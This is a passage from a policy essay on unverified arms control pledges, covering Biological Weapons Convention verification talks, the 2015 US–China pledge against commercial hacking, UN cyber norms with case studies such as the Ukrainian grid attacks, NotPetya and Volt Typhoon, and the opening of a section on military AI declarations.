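A more serious version would have faced the old problem that false alarms can outnumber real detections when violators are rare. Suppose an AI system scans publications, purchases and satellite images covering 50,000 laboratories, five of which are making weapons. It flags 90% of the guilty laboratories and 1% of the innocent ones. Even with these generous, invented figures, it would flag about 500 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. Someone would then have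 to visit the flagged sites, and the convention gives nobody the right to do that. Russia would also have to trust software built by the United States, or vice versa. Fluegel says that experts disagree about how useful AI will be for verification, but that none of them expects it to close the verification gap alone.

### What the parties are negotiating now

The working group missed its first deadline. CBW Events reports that when the group's December 2025 session closed, it had only just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. The annual meeting of all the parties followed, and lasted one day instead of the planned three because the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. They did schedule three more sessions of the working group for 2026.

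The draft would create another working group to design a verification system. In the October 2025 version, the group would develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance" and consider mandatory declarations, site visits, investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation to run them. The measures should provide credible and timely evidence of compliance or non-compliance. That is closer to the standard American officials applied in the 1990s than to the looser aim of transparency that most Western governments had adopted by 2001, and it may be just as hard to meet.

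According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), by February 2026 all the parties accepted that the 2027 review conference should create this group, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to deal only with Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Other delegations wanted it to cover every obligation in the treaty, including Article X's promise to share technology, so that a rich country that refused to sell equipment could also be accused of non-compliance. They also argued over the words "legally-binding". Some said that no voluntary verification system had ever worked, and others answered that voluntary measures could reinforce a binding core.

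On 21 August 2026 a Dutch diplomat produced a compromise on scope, which the chairman put to the room and adopted within minutes, according to a United Nations transcript. It follows the structure of Article I. The new group would discuss forbidden activities, then germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. The compromise sets these topics but gives experts little guidance on how to approach them. The day before, the same diplomat had still listed the legal status of any future system among the open problems.

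By the end of that session the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft. That figure somewhat overstates their progress, because every agreement is provisional until they accept the entire text, and the hardest part remained. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls, where some states want easier access to equipment and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. The same dispute hampered the talks that ended in 2001. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also held up several passages, and any one of the three could block the report.

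The working group is due to hold its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The parties will then meet from 14 to 16 December and choose dates for the 2027 review conference. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a briefing note for the Pugwash movement of scientists, Espona, Roul and colleagues (2026) call for that conference to lay the foundations of a verification regime, a permanent institution and a body to review new science. Under the October 2025 draft, the group on verification would normally report to the following review conference, in 2032. Even on that schedule, the parties would be deciding on inspection sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

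Bencini warned in August that if the delegates fail in December "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that governments would pay for another four years of talks, and has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no clause on sharing technology for states to quarrel over and would provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks. But the Protocol forbids only the use of germ weapons, so it would not stop a state from keeping them in secret.

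## The 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other that their governments would not steal business secrets by hacking. Neither could inspect the other's hackers, but theft by hacking, unlike a hidden stock of germ weapons, has a victim who may find traces of the break-in. Private security companies were already counting Chinese break-ins, so outsiders can measure the effect of this pledge better than that of any other cyber pledge.

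Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the promise in Washington on 25 September. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government will steal intellectual property by hacking, or "knowingly support" such theft, to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Intellectual property here includes trade secrets and other confidential business information.

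The promise did not cover ordinary spying. China could still read American officials' email, or even steal fighter aircraft plans from a private company for its air force, without breaking it. To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show that hackers took something, that the government ordered or knowingly supported the theft, and that the purpose was to help a company compete. The traces on a victim's network usually prove only the first.

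The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, to hold high-level talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. These confidence-building measures gave neither side a right to inspect the other's agencies. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the White House transcript of the presidents' joint appearance, Xi said that China opposed the theft of commercial secrets, so he could make the promise without admitting anything. Obama said that the United States did not hack for commercial gain. The promise therefore required about as little change from Washington as the germ weapons ban had after Nixon gave up the weapons.

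### The threats that came first

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years, mostly in private. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts that the Pentagon directly accused the Chinese military in May 2013, but that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance then made it awkward for Washington to criticize other countries' hacking.

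In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first time the United States had brought such charges against foreign government personnel. China warned that the charges would damage cooperation. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the charges showed that American investigators could identify individuals inside a foreign army. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the assets of people or companies involved in serious hacking. By late summer, newspapers reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese firms and individuals.

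On 16 September, nine days before the promise, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. At the news conference after the deal, he said the question now was "are words followed by actions", and he continued to threaten sanctions, which he said could punish past thefts as well as future ones.

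### What FireEye counted

FireEye published its study in June 2016, nine months after the promise. It had followed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or otherwise serving the Chinese state. They included military units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and FireEye doubted that Beijing directed them all to the same degree. It counted a compromise whenever one of these groups got into a victim's network from outside, even if the group stole nothing. It found 262 compromises going back to early 2013, with 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories.

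FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. The number of active groups fell from 60–70 to 13 over roughly the same period. The monthly figures must include continuing intrusions as well as new ones, because 262 intrusions over forty months is fewer than seven new ones a month. Part of the fall may therefore reflect victims removing hackers who had been in their networks for years.

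FireEye's most important finding was that the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. The numbers dropped further just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought the Chinese might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The company concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" and not a turning point.

Some hacking continued. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, though FireEye saw no data leave. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company from August 2015 to March 2016, apparently to send them out. FireEye could not say whether either case broke the promise. Navigation software is useful to both missile designers and car makers, and only someone who knew where the files ended up could tell whom the hackers were serving.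 The germ weapons ban has the same weakness because it also defines a breach by the purpose of the activity.

### Why the intrusions fell

The timing of the decline fits American pressure fairly well, since it began within weeks of the first indictments, but it also fits changes inside China. Xi had been campaigning against corruption since early 2013, and his targets included officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own ends. A military hacker who sold stolen designs to a local company was doing that. In February 2014 Xi took personal charge of a new body for internet security. The larger military reorganisation, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only on 31 December 2015. That was too late to have started the decline, though officers may have anticipated it.

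Domestic reform and American pressure may have worked together. *Attribution by Indictment*, a law article about these prosecutions, cites the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith's argument that public accusations from Washington helped Xi to centralise power and fight corruption. On this view, the indictments helped him by exposing what his own officers were doing.

FireEye saw no sign that the groups had changed together, as they should have if Xi had simply ordered the hacking to stop. One group kept breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools. A second replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them. A third stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, but still used hacked American servers as a base.

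Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab said that Chinese-speaking groups had been attacking Russian agencies and technology firms much more since late 2015, along with targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently switched from the American energy industry to Russian diplomats, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016). These groups were still hacking, so this evidence favours American pressure over reform as the explanation. The attacks on Russia also reflect poorly on unenforced promises, because China and Russia had agreed in May 2015 not to attack each other's networks, with no Russian threat of sanctions behind the agreement. However, the decline FireEye recorded covered the 25 other countries and territories as well as the United States, and most of those had made no threats, so American pressure is unlikely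 to be the whole explanation.

The count may also have fallen because the hackers became harder to detect. *Attribution by Indictment* cites a Washington Post report of November 2015 that China was moving commercial hacking from the army to a civilian agency, whose operators might well have been more careful. But to explain the whole fall, they would have had to become far better at hiding. If FireEye could see half of all active intrusions in April 2014 and the true number did not change, it would have been seeing only about one in 28 two years later. The counts for the last months are also probably too low, since victims had not yet discovered some of the intrusions when FireEye published. A more serious objection is that the number of intrusions is a poor measure of what hackers steal. FireEye thought the remaining threat was more focused and still successful.

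FireEye's view was also limited because it saw most clearly where it had customers. It had 3,100 of them in 67 countries, as its manager Jen Weedon told a congressional commission in June 2015 (Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). The study also came out about two years after the decline began, so a government that relied on such studies could learn of a change very late. But Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials, who had sources that FireEye lacked, largely agreed with the study's conclusion. The fall was probably real, though smaller than the graph suggests.

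### The accusations of 2018

In the spring of 2018 the US Trade Representative, the office that runs American trade policy, concluded that China was still breaking into American companies' networks to steal commercial information. Its report helped justify new tariffs on Chinese goods. Other officials and experts were less sure that China had broken its promise. Charlie Mitchell reported their views that July in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. Christopher Painter, who had been the State Department's top cyber official, said the report did not clearly show a violation. The report's only specific example from after 2015 was an indictment of a Chinese technology company, and Painter wanted to know whether the state had directed the hacking or was merely "associated" with the hackers. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS said "most people think [the 2015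 deal] is holding". An industry source said the theft companies could observe had decreased but not gone away.

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two members of a hacking group known as APT10. Prosecutors said the men worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. APT10 had broken into firms that run other companies' computer systems, and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. One such break-in can expose many companies, which is another reason not to rely on the number of intrusions. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the activity "violates the commitment that China made", according to Next TV's *Justice Charges Chinese Hackers*.

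According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the hacking campaigns of the two men charged in 2018 ran from about 2006 to 2018, including the period in which FireEye saw the decline. If that is right, at least one group with ties to the civilian service never stopped, although people often describe the charges as showing that China had resumed commercial hacking. The charges have not been tested at trial, because the men were in China. But the link to the Ministry of State Security agrees with the earlier report that the work had moved from soldiers to civilian spies.

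At most, the evidence supports a real reduction in theft from American companies that began in mid-2014 and lasted perhaps three or four years. Later assessments were gloomier. In 2020, Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, by the China scholar Robert Williams, cited media and government reports suggesting that Chinese state-sponsored theft had not meaningfully diminished. The essay was prompted by charges over the 2017 theft of millions of Americans' personal records from a credit agency. But a spy service would want such records for its own purposes, so that theft may not have broken the 2015 promise.

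### Whether the promise added anything to the threat

The strongest argument for the 2015 promise is that it worked because it was backed by a threat. Painter said it took two years of pressure to get China to negotiate. In the earlier model's terms, the indictments made exposure more likely and the threatened sanctions made it more damaging. But the decline began over a year before the promise, so the threat could in principle have caused all of it alone. Counting only from the date of the promise may slightly understate its effect, because governments sometimes start to comply while they are still negotiating. That could explain the drop in the summer of 2015, but it is unlikely to explain the one in 2014.

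The promise could give China a way to satisfy the United States. A threat works only if the other side knows what it must do to avoid the penalty, and Obama could hardly demand that China stop spying altogether while American agencies spied on China. The promise set a rule that both governments said they accepted. It also let Xi back down without admitting guilt. Sanctions in September 2015 might have provoked retaliation and left the rule in dispute, though nobody can know how China would have responded.

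China also made similar promises to Britain, Japan, Australia and the G20 group of large economies. When the United States brought the APT10 charges, the British foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said the hacking broke China's promises to Britain and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) also lists statements on the case from Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The promises let these governments accuse China of breaking its word, much as the germ weapons ban had helped the governments that confronted Gorbachev. If China had promised nothing, they could still have complained of theft, but China could have answered that every country spies.

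The accusations had few consequences for China. The Trump administration had planned to sanction Chinese companies that profited from the hacking but held back to protect its trade talks, according to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a news report reposted by Miller Politics. Some officials complained privately that the indictments would do little by themselves. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued that years of charging hackers who would never stand trial in the United States had failed to deter the theft. Whether such charges deter anyone is still contested, and a 2019 Lawfare article described two camps.

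By then, China faced tariffs over a long list of trade complaints, and keeping the promise would not have spared it from them. Nor did breaking the promise bring the sanctions that Obama had threatened. Painter had expected China to keep its word even if relations got worse, partly because it had promised other countries the same thing. If the Justice Department's account is right, he was too optimistic. The case gives some support to the view that a pledge works when a threat backs it, but the threat has to depend on whether the other side keeps the pledge.

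### Monitoring without inspectors, and vigilance

Private companies and intelligence agencies supplied much of the information that agreed verification would have provided. They could tell that break-ins had become rarer, and they could often name the groups responsible. Inspectors might not have learned much more, because neither country was likely to let foreigners watch its spies at work. Anyone checking for commercial theft would also have seen the legitimate spying. But this monitoring was slow and inconclusive. In July 2018, nearly three years after the promise, well-informed Americans still disagreed about whether China was keeping it. The twice-yearly talks could not settle the matter either, because they were set up to review how well each side answered requests for help.

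There is little sign that the US government lowered its guard. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported the promise but remained wary of China. In November 2015 an American official said there was no sign that the hacking had stopped, according to a press report cited by the IP Commission, a private American body that studies intellectual property theft. The State Department was still monitoring compliance in 2018. Some experts thought that summer that the deal was holding, although prosecutors say APT10 was still active at the time. This was the nearest thing to false assurance, and it did not stop investigators from building their case.

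Companies had even less reason to relax their defences. The promise did not cover criminals, Russian hackers or Chinese spies looking for military secrets, and companies needed the same defences against them as against thieves working for commercial rivals. A company that weakened its defences because of the promise would have been exposed to these other attackers. A germ weapons ban, by contrast, can tempt a government to neglect defences that it needs for little else.

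## United Nations norms and off-limits targets in cyberspace, 2015–2026

Obama's 2015 deal with Xi on commercial hacking covered theft. That summer, a United Nations group drew up rules about damage, including which targets states should leave alone. These rules are political commitments for every state, and nobody inspects compliance. Unlike the deal with Xi, they came without a threat of sanctions.

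### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

Experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under three of them, states should not attack critical infrastructure, harm or misuse the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, or knowingly let anyone launch wrongful attacks from their territory. The other eight mostly call for useful actions, such as protecting their own infrastructure, helping a victim that asks, reporting software flaws and weighing all the evidence before blaming anyone.

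Under the infrastructure norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its use in serving the public. An American draft from October 2014, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, has nearly the same wording. The agreed version added that the activity must be contrary to the state's obligations under international law. This narrows the norm, because the laws of war allow some attacks on infrastructure, and governments disagree about what else international law forbids in cyberspace. Each state also decides which infrastructure is critical. Ghana lists thirteen sectors and the United States sixteen.

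On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. A new group of experts broke up in June 2017 without agreeing on a report, largely because of disputes over international law. The Assembly then set up two parallel bodies: an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group, open to every member, proposed by Russia. Both endorsed the norms in 2021. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* describes the framework as "politically binding" on all members since then, but adds that agreement alone has not been enough.

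A second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. The report reaffirmed the norms and created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to replace the temporary groups that had met since 2004. Negotiators weakened the text to reach consensus. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that they cut the report down over three revisions and left the forum to debate matters that the first draft would have settled. They also dropped a proposed group on international law. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), which campaigns for human rights online, some European states and the United States had worried that such a group would open the way to a binding treaty.

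All 193 UN members took part in launching the UN Global Mechanism in March 2026, and its first full session ran from 20 to 24 July under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* records mainly procedural results. Delegates adopted an agenda and prepared two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build their defences. They also argued about objections that had excluded some outside experts. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and proposed cyber exercises run by the UN, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association. The thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

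The forum discussed the norms on 21 July, and the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automated transcript, records 35 statements. Most speakers wanted states to carry out the existing eleven norms before writing more. China and Iran wanted new ones, and Cuba wanted a treaty with permanent monitoring. Ukraine answered the argument for a treaty by pointing out that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia had broken it anyway. The United States did not speak on the norms, and Russia spoke only to reply to Ukraine's accusation that it had attacked energy, telecommunications and transport. Russia called the charge groundless and said that no country violated the norms more brazenly than Ukraine, and the forum has no procedure for checking either side's claims.

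Vanuatu asked what the commitments require and "how do we know they are being met?" The usual answer was a voluntary checklist. The Netherlands proposed that states report on themselves, and cited as a model a paper in which the European Union describes the laws, agencies and procedures it has set up to carry out the norms. Such a report can show that a country has an emergency response team, but not whether its military hackers are inside a neighbour's power grid. The yearly reports that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention have a similar weakness. When diplomats speak of implementing the norms, they mostly mean improving defence, which is worthwhile but different from restraint.

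Better defence brings some benefits that states can observe. When ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, encrypted Tonga's national health records, partner governments sent help. Tonga told the forum that they had acted in the spirit of the norms, though they might have helped in any case. *The Relationship Between the Biological Weapons Convention and Cybersecurity*, published in 2015 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that political calculation decides which victims of cyberattacks get help, as it does after natural disasters.

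### The sixteen sectors

In May 2021, criminals believed to be in Russia used ransomware against Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down the main fuel line to the American east coast for several days. President Joe Biden tried to set clearer limits when he met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June. He gave Putin a list of sixteen sectors that he said should be "off limits" to attack, and warned that the United States would respond in cyberspace if Russia broke the rules.

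The list was the American government's existing catalogue of critical infrastructure. It covered energy, water, hospitals, food, banks and dams, but also "commercial facilities", which includes shopping malls and casinos. Biden could hardly have retaliated for an attack on a casino, so the list was too long to be a believable red line. Putin did not publicly accept it, so it was closer to a warning than an agreement, although the two governments agreed to hold expert talks.

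Sixteen days after the summit, a gang called REvil used a flaw in software made by Kaseya to lock the files of as many as 1,500 businesses. In September another gang, BlackMatter, attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa. BlackMatter had publicly promised to spare critical infrastructure, but it told the cooperative that the promise didn't cover it. That month the deputy director of the FBI said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. In January 2022, however, Russia's security service arrested fourteen alleged members of REvil, and American officials said one of them was behind the attack on the pipeline. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the expert talks ended.

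The arrests are the best evidence that the list, or the pressure that came with it, had some effect. But they were also an easy favour for Russia to grant when it wanted other things from the United States, and Russia did not sustain them as a policy. In 2024 a Russian-speaking gang severely disrupted Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of American medical payments. In December 2025 American prosecutors accused the Russian government of backing two hacker groups that had attacked water systems, a meat plant and other targets in sectors on Biden's list.

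No publicly known Russian cyberattack has caused a large blackout or a similar disaster in the United States since 2021, but none had before then either, so this is not evidence that the list of off-limits targets worked.

### Three operations set against the norm

The first known cyberattack to cause a blackout took place on 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms. Hackers had entered the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies months earlier through infected email attachments. On the afternoon of the attack, they took over the operators' screens, opened the circuit breakers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the failure. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, malware built to control grid equipment cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

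These attacks were obvious because the lights went out and operators in one control room watched the cursor move by itself. Identifying the attacker was harder. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, and investigators recovered the malicious code, but other governments did not formally accuse Russian military intelligence, the GRU, until 2020. If the GRU was responsible, the attacks were a very clear breach of the infrastructure norm. Russia denies involvement.

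NotPetya followed in June 2017, days after the UN experts had failed to agree. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself between computers. It displayed a ransom demand but had no working way to restore the files. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, then spread to firms such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion. The attack on Ukrainian services broke the norm. It is less clear whether the damage to Maersk did, because the norm covers only intentional damage and the attackers may not have planned for the code to spread so far.

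In May 2023 Microsoft and five allied governments reported that a group of Chinese state hackers, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. American agencies added in February 2024 that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water services. The hackers used the administrators' own tools, which left few traces, and took little of intelligence value. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. China denied the accusation.

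Volt Typhoon probably did not break the infrastructure norm, because it neither damaged nor impaired the services. The norm works like a promise not to use a weapon, and Volt Typhoon looks like possession of one. In July 2026 China told the UN forum that states should not use cyber means to damage energy, transport or water systems, a position it could hold without contradiction while keeping access to all three.

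| Operation | Breach of the infrastructure norm, if the accusation is true | Delay before allied governments formally blamed the state | Main consequences for the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Yes | Three to four years | EU sanctions; American charges against six GRU officers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes in Ukraine, less clear elsewhere | Under eight months | American and EU sanctions; the same charges |
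| Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023 | Probably not | More than four years after some of the break-ins | Public exposure; a court-ordered clean-up of hijacked American routers |

None of these penalties hurt much. The six officers were in Russia and have not stood trial, and the GRU was already under sanctions for other reasons. Lucas Kello, an Oxford scholar, says that Western nations have a "glaring punishment problem" in cyberspace, where leaders repeatedly warn about attacks and the attacks continue (Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*). In the earlier model, a state that causes a blackout or a NotPetya has a high chance of exposure, say 90%, but loses little if exposed, say 10. Adding 5 for the internal loss from breaking a promise gives a total of 14. That is slightly less than the 15 for a state with a secret weapon, which had only a 20% chance of exposure but would lose 50 if exposed. The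 figures are invented, but they show why easy detection need not make a promise stronger.

Three cases cannot show whether the norms changed the behaviour of states in general, and the available data can't either. The best-known academic collection, the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, covers several years on each side of 2015, from 2000 to 2020, but it includes only publicly known operations between rival states. Security companies and governments became much more willing to report operations over those years. If the true number of attacks fell from 100 to 80 while the share made public rose from 20% to 40%, the count would rise from 20 to 32, and the norms would appear to have failed even if they had caused the fall. As with the germ weapons ban, there are also hardly any states outside the norms to compare with.

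### What the norms add to an accusation

The best argument for the norms is that they help governments accuse one another. *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the UN framework a common language for states to set out and enforce their expectations. Switzerland told the forum in July that the norms let countries assess one another's actions.

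Governments were slow to cite the norms when they accused other states of cyberattacks. When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, it called the attack reckless and indiscriminate but did not mention the norms or international law. In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis wrote that states rarely cited international law when they complained about cyberattacks, and that the states they accused denied the charge or said nothing, and then carried on as before.

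Finnemore and Hollis nevertheless think that accusations matter, because they can do more than shame the culprit. Accusers can also use them to warn other possible victims or to show an audience what conduct they consider unacceptable. If enough governments repeat the complaint, it may help create a new rule. On this view, norms and accusations strengthen each other over time, even if the first few accusations change nothing.

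In July 2022, hackers knocked out many of the Albanian government's online services. In September, Albania blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff a day to leave. The White House supported Albania and cited the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. It also noted that Albania considered the government networks critical, a decision the norm leaves to each state. Two days later, the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Accusers had by then learned to use the norm, and they acted together quickly. But within days hackers attacked Albania's border control system, and Albania blamed Iran for that too.

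It is hard to say how much the norm contributed. Several governments had already joined in blaming Russia for NotPetya without citing any norm, and NATO allies would presumably have supported Albania anyway. The promise on commercial hacking was more useful to China's accusers, because China could no longer use the excuse that every country spies. But almost nobody defends switching off another country's electricity in peacetime. The accused states deny doing it rather than claim a right to do it, and a norm does not help prove that they did.

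Accusers need evidence that others will believe. Companies and think tanks have proposed an international body to investigate who was behind an attack. Eichensehr (2020) argues that such a body should add to the governments and private companies that now make accusations, not replace them, because many independent accusers are more likely to improve defences and deter attackers. A single body would also be easier to obstruct. The UN forum decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States could stop it from creating an investigator.

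The norm about territory may be more useful than the infrastructure norm because it leaves an accuser with less to prove. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* observes that the most advanced states can now identify the machines behind an intrusion fairly easily, but still struggle to establish which person or government is legally responsible. A victim who knows only where the machines or the gang are can still ask the host government to act, and can complain if it refuses. Washington made this sort of demand about REvil. The host can reply that it didn't know or that it lacks the means to act, which may be true of small states with few investigators.

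### Whether the norms restrain only the law-abiding

James Van de Velde, a former American arms control negotiator, makes the sceptics' case in The Cipher Brief. He thinks that Russia will break the infrastructure norm whenever it can do so covertly, while American lawyers and diplomats insist on obeying it. Cyber weapons have to be in place before a crisis begins, he argues, so a country that holds back in peacetime will have nothing to use in war. Washington will miss some violations and keep quiet about others to avoid revealing how it found them. Because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage, he expects the State Department to give up useful spying to look compliant.

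The Volt Typhoon case supports part of this. The hackers went undetected in some networks for years, and China had a denial ready. But the American government went public with detailed guidance on how to find the intruders, which revealed to them much about how it had found them.

Public evidence suggests that the norms restrain the United States about as little as they restrain Russia, contrary to the claim that they constrain American operations. In 2018, three years after endorsing the norms, the United States made it easier for its armed forces to launch cyber operations. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had been placing malicious code in Russia's power grid as a warning, though President Donald Trump denied the story. After American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January 2026, Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone out because of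 "a certain expertise that we have". How the norm on critical infrastructure applies to that military operation depends on whether the operation was lawful, but the episode does not suggest that the norm held the United States back. Secret files may record other operations that officials rejected because of the norms.

Van de Velde also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. He says that the norm is pointless because damaging infrastructure in peacetime is already illegal and states already refrain from it, but he also says that it will cripple the United States. The norm could do that only if American officials read it as a ban on placing weapons in advance, which its text does not mention. His point about war is stronger. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the UN forum in July that cyber operations in recent conflicts had cut off power, water and banking and had affected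 medical facilities. In wartime the laws of war, which armies also break, matter more than the eleven norms.

Borghard and Lonergan object to cyber arms control in general. Missile negotiators can count each side's weapons and judge whether the result is stable. Borghard and Lonergan argue that a country's strength in cyberspace depends largely on the skill of its hackers, many of whom don't work for the government, and that a tool made for one network may be useless against another. New techniques also appear with little warning, so an agreement could be out of date before states sign it. Even a proven breach would be hard to punish fairly, because the victim may discover it long afterwards and have no comparable way to retaliate.

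The first half of this is a good argument against limits on cyber weapons, but the UN norms set no such limits. People can see that a substation has failed without knowing how many hackers Russia employs. Brazil told the forum that the norms had lasted because they describe actions rather than technologies, which answers the worry that they would become outdated. Violations are still hard to punish, and Borghard and Lonergan prefer confidence-building measures.

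Supporters of a full cyber treaty say that other agreements have overcome worse verification problems. Their best argument is that checks would be needed only after an attack, and the investigation could be slow because a state can impose sanctions months later. Their model is the nuclear test ban, whose planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories gives every member data that most could not collect alone. A shared laboratory for investigating cyberattacks might do the same for small countries. But seismographs can record an explosion without anyone's permission, while the evidence of a cyberattack is held on the victim's private networks and by intelligence agencies, which seldom share their sources. Some supporters also count the biological weapons ban as a success, which is hard to accept because the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of it.

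### How far the comparison with germ weapons holds

CFR argues that the germ weapons ban is a poor model for cyberspace. Many governments gave up germ weapons because they saw little use in them, but they use hacking for police work, espionage, sabotage and war. CFR says people compare the two fields because both are dual-use, knowledge of both has spread around the world, and research in both is hard to distinguish from weapons development.

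This weakens stigma as a restraint. A government caught with an anthrax bomb has to deny it, but a government can recruit military hackers openly. In cyberspace, stigma can apply only to certain targets and effects, and there are signs that it does. After the pipeline attack, even the gang responsible said it had not meant to cause trouble for society, and no government has openly boasted of attacking a hospital. But a stigma on targets is easier to evade than a stigma on a weapon, because an attacker can claim, as BlackMatter did, that a particular victim was not critical.

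The use of a cyber weapon is much easier to notice than the possession of a germ weapon. The Soviet programme went unproven for more than fourteen years after the germ weapons ban took effect, while Ukrainian operators knew within minutes that someone was attacking their grid. A promise not to cause blackouts is therefore unverifiable only in a limited sense, because outsiders will know that a blackout has happened and will usually have a good idea of who caused it, though perhaps not soon or surely enough to act.

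Hidden access of the Volt Typhoon kind falls between the two. Like a secret stock of germs, it can go unnoticed for years, and its purpose is open to dispute. But the victim can search its own network for hidden access without asking anyone, whereas an inspector needs permission to enter a violator's laboratory. The same search also removes the threat, so a government would do much the same thing whether it distrusted the norm or wanted to check compliance with it. Either way, it has little reason to lower its guard, and there is no good evidence that the norms have led any government to do so.

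A norm against planting such access in power and water systems would therefore be easier to check than the germ weapons ban, though victims would still miss some intrusions and argue about others. The great powers would also have to give up more than they do under the existing norm, including preparations they value and perhaps some spying. Nobody proposed such a norm in the July debate on norms.

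## AI pledges made without verification, 2023–2026

States' promises about military AI since 2023 mostly concern how their own forces test software and who decides to act on its output. These practices are less visible than the damage that the cyber norms mostly describe, which a victim can see.

### Principles for military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest "call to action". At the same meeting the United States published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the final version that November, and by late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

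The declaration has no legal force and no inspectors. States that endorse it say they will check that their AI weapons are lawful, train the people who use them, test the systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. A breach would usually be an omission, such as a skipped test, and other countries would probably learn of it only after an accident. Even a visible change can be hard to judge against the declaration, which calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing". In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its independent weapons-testing office, whose work includes AI systems, by about half, but it can still say that its remaining testing is appropriate.

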